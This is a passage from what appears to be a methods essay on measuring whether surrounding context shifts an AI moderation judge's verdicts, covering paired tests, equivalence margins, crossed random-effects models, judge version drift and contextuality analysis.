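and the 95% interval would be about 8 ± 2.4 points, or from 5.6 to 10.4. Chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large. To get $U$, the experimenter also needs the repeats in the new context. If 4% of targets flip there too, $U$ is 8 points, but if 8% do, it is only 6.

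The two rates come from the same targets, which usually makes the estimate more precise. If 25 targets flip in both comparisons, 15 only on the repeat and 95 only with the new context, the interval narrows to about ±2.0. McNemar's test uses this pairing. It counts only the targets that flip in one comparison and not the other, and calculates how rarely a fair coin would split that many tosses at least as unevenly. The test gives Jalal-Kamali's reported *p*-value of 0.000049 if 24 labels changed only without the note and 3 changed only on the repeat.

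Reusing contexts, by contrast, makes the estimate less precise. If twenty contexts serve fifty targets each, one unusually alarming plot could account for many of the flips, and those flips would not be independent evidence about harmful contexts in general. Even a slight tendency for targets with the same context to flip together (a correlation of 0.05) widens the interval from ±2.4 to about ±3.9. Adding contexts would then improve precision more than adding targets.

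#### Showing that there is no effect

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the context has no effect, since a small or noisy experiment can miss a real one. An equivalence test instead assumes there is a meaningful effect unless the data rule it out. The experimenter decides in advance which effects are too small to matter, and concludes that there is no meaningful effect only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that range.

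Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points in either direction, and 4% of targets flip on a repeat while 4.5% flip with the new context. With 1,000 targets, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.0 to just under 2.0 points, so the experimenter can conclude that any effect is too small to matter. With 250 targets and the same flip rates, the interval would run from −2.5 to 3.5, and the experimenter could not rule out an effect larger than the margin.

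The margin should depend on the consequences of a flipped verdict for the operator. A company that suspends users after a single flag can tolerate fewer extra flips than one that sends flagged messages to a reviewer. Sunkavalli used an equivalence test with a margin set in advance. He predicted that new versions of a model would change how strictly it graded but not its agreement with human graders, counting a shift of less than 0.02 on a standard measure of agreement as no change. The prediction failed because agreement also changed in four of the five comparisons.

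### Crossing judges, targets and contexts

Sunkavalli's essay experiment is a good template for the overall structure. Twelve models graded 2,377 Portuguese and English essays, nearly all of them at least three times. In this crossed design, every judge grades every essay, so a difference between judges can't come from one of them receiving worse essays. Human graders could not work at this scale, since the whole project took 110,571 model calls.

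The crossing revealed a difference in leniency that the usual measure, correlation with human grades, had missed. For the Portuguese essays, all the models' correlations fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model's grades averaged 219 points higher than the strictest model's, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. If an experiment gave one judge the harmful contexts and another the harmless ones, such a gap could easily look like an effect of context.

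A crossed experiment on juxtaposition effects could use the following statistical model for the yes/no verdicts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{flag})}{P(\text{pass})} = \mu + a_i + u_j + b_k + w_{ik} + N n_k + G m_k + (D + v_j)\,h_k$$

Here $a_i$ is how harmful target $i$ looks, $u_j$ is how strict judge $j$ is, $b_k$ is the effect peculiar to context $k$, and $w_{ik}$ is the effect peculiar to pairing target $i$ with context $k$. The variable $n_k$ is 1 for neutral contexts, $m_k$ is 1 for contexts with a harmful or harmless tone, and $h_k$ is ½ for a harmful tone and −½ for a harmless one. All the context terms are zero when there is no context.

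$D$ (the difference between harmful and harmless contexts) and $G$ (the general effect of having either) mean the same as they did for earlier verdicts, but are now in log-odds. The term $v_j$ lets $D$ differ between judges. Neutral text has its own coefficient, $N$, because its effect need not fall midway between those of harmful and harmless contexts.

The terms $a_i$, $u_j$, $b_k$, $w_{ik}$ and $v_j$ are crossed random effects. The model treats the targets, judges and contexts as samples from larger groups, so its margin of error covers targets and contexts that the experimenter didn't choose. Szaszkó and Loebus included a random effect for students but none for faces or photographs, so their standard errors apply to new students looking at the same faces and photographs. A different set of faces might give a different answer. A parallel model of the harm scores can detect shifts too small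 to cross the threshold.

With six judges, seven conditions and two runs of every prompt, 1,000 targets would take 168,000 calls, half for the yes/no verdicts and half for the scores. That is about 1.5 times as many as Sunkavalli made. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, which the experimenter could do for a random subset of the targets.

#### Judges that change during the experiment

Companies sometimes update or withdraw models in the middle of a study. Sunkavalli had every judge grade the same 12 essays at temperature zero at the start, middle and end. These checks showed that one provider had withdrawn its model between the Portuguese and English parts. All five version changes Sunkavalli tested altered how strictly the model graded, by up to 133 points.

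If an experimenter ran all the harmless contexts in one week and all the harmful ones in the next, a model update between the two would look like a juxtaposition effect. Running the conditions for each target together, in random order, prevents this.

Sunkavalli also fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data and reported the predictions that failed. This would be especially valuable here, because seven conditions, three kinds of target and several judges offer many opportunities to find one striking difference. But the essay experiment did not vary the context, and all its judges ran on one company's servers, so it can inform the structure of this experiment but not the effect sizes to expect.

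### Looking inside open models

The film researchers added brain measurements to their ratings, and experimenters can do something similar with models whose internal states they can read. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) describes a way to extract a model's judgement from those states, separately from its written answer. Negating the question or reversing the meaning of the possible answers lowered the AUROC of the written verdicts by 0.127 but that of the extracted judgement by only 0.024, which means the models had mostly kept their assessment and expressed it wrongly.

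Those were changes to the instructions, and surrounding material may have a different effect. If a burglary plot changed the verdict but the extracted judgement stayed the same, a developer might get better verdicts by reading the internal states. If both changed, the context would have altered the model's assessment. An operator who sees only the verdict would get the same error in either case.

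### What contextuality analysis adds

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, tested whether a pronoun for one person changes a model's guess about another person's gender. In a typical item, a mechanic calls a customer, and the model must choose whether "he" or "she" has completed the repair. In some versions, an earlier sentence uses "he" or "her" for the customer. The customer's gender is irrelevant to the mechanic's, yet all five models tended to repeat it. In four of the five models, unrelated sentences without pronouns shifted the answers less, which suggests that the link between context and target matters for models too.

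A model that simply leaned towards the last pronoun it had read would show a shift in how often it answered "she". Contextuality analysis, a method that also has uses in quantum physics, asks whether any dependence on context remains after allowing for all such shifts. It works on pairs of answers. Suppose a judge rates responses A and B together in two different prompts, with a flag counting as +1 and a pass as −1. In the simplest case, the pair is contextual if

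$$\big|\langle A_1B_1\rangle - \langle A_2B_2\rangle\big| > \big|\langle A_1\rangle - \langle A_2\rangle\big| + \big|\langle B_1\rangle - \langle B_2\rangle\big|,$$

where the subscripts stand for the two prompts and the angle brackets for averages over many runs. The left side measures how much the relationship between the two verdicts changes. The right side measures how much each verdict changes by itself.

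For example, the judge might flag each response half the time in both prompts, but always give A and B the same verdict in the first prompt and opposite verdicts in the second. The left side is then 2 and the right side is 0. Neither $D$ nor $U$ would detect anything, because each response has the same chance of a flag in both prompts.

Between 19% and 52% of the 180 sentence pairs were contextual by this kind of test, depending on the model. The figures can also change with the order of the pronouns in the prompt. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, more than a quarter of pairs were contextual when the masculine pronoun came first, but only 3% were when the feminine one did. The researchers did not test people, who might also let one person's pronoun influence their guess about another's.

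The proposed experiment gets one verdict from each conversation, so it has no pairs to analyse. An extra arm with two targets in each prompt would provide them, and would be most useful to someone who grades in batches. Kumar, Flint and colleagues argue that no general correction can remove this kind of dependence between verdicts in the same prompt. If so, an operator who found it would have to grade the items separately, because moving the threshold wouldn't help.

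### Which results would support which conclusion

| Conclusion | Harmful minus harmless contexts ($D$) | Flips beyond noise ($U$) |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | Clearly positive | Above the noise floor, mainly with toned contexts |
| Contrast | Clearly negative | Above the noise floor, mainly with toned contexts |
| General unsettling | Within the margin for no effect | Above the noise floor, with neutral contexts as well |
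| No effect | Within the margin for no effect | Within the margin for no effect, for every kind of context |

A judge might also become stricter or more lenient after any added text, including train timetables. $D$ would then be close to zero, while $N$ and $G$ would both be positive or both negative. The mere presence of context would cause this shift, and a new threshold could correct most of it. If added text instead unsettled verdicts generally, $N$ and $G$ would be small, but the spread of $w_{ik}$ would be large because each pairing would move the verdict differently.

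These conclusions apply to one judge at a time, because opposite effects like those Guerra and colleagues found could cancel in an average over judges. Each kind of target also needs separate analysis. If assimilation occurs only on borderline targets, that would be a reason to send close calls to a second judge, but if it occurs on plainly harmless targets, that would be a reason to stop using the judge in that setting.

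"No effect" is good news only if the judge also changed its verdict when the context contained a fact that mattered.

The two framings would help explain any assimilation. If it appears only when the turns come from the same user, the judge is probably treating them as evidence about that user. Whether the human raters found relevant facts would then help show if that inference was reasonable. If assimilation is just as strong when the heading attributes the turns to a stranger, their harmful tone is probably affecting the verdict, and an operator could remove them without losing any evidence.
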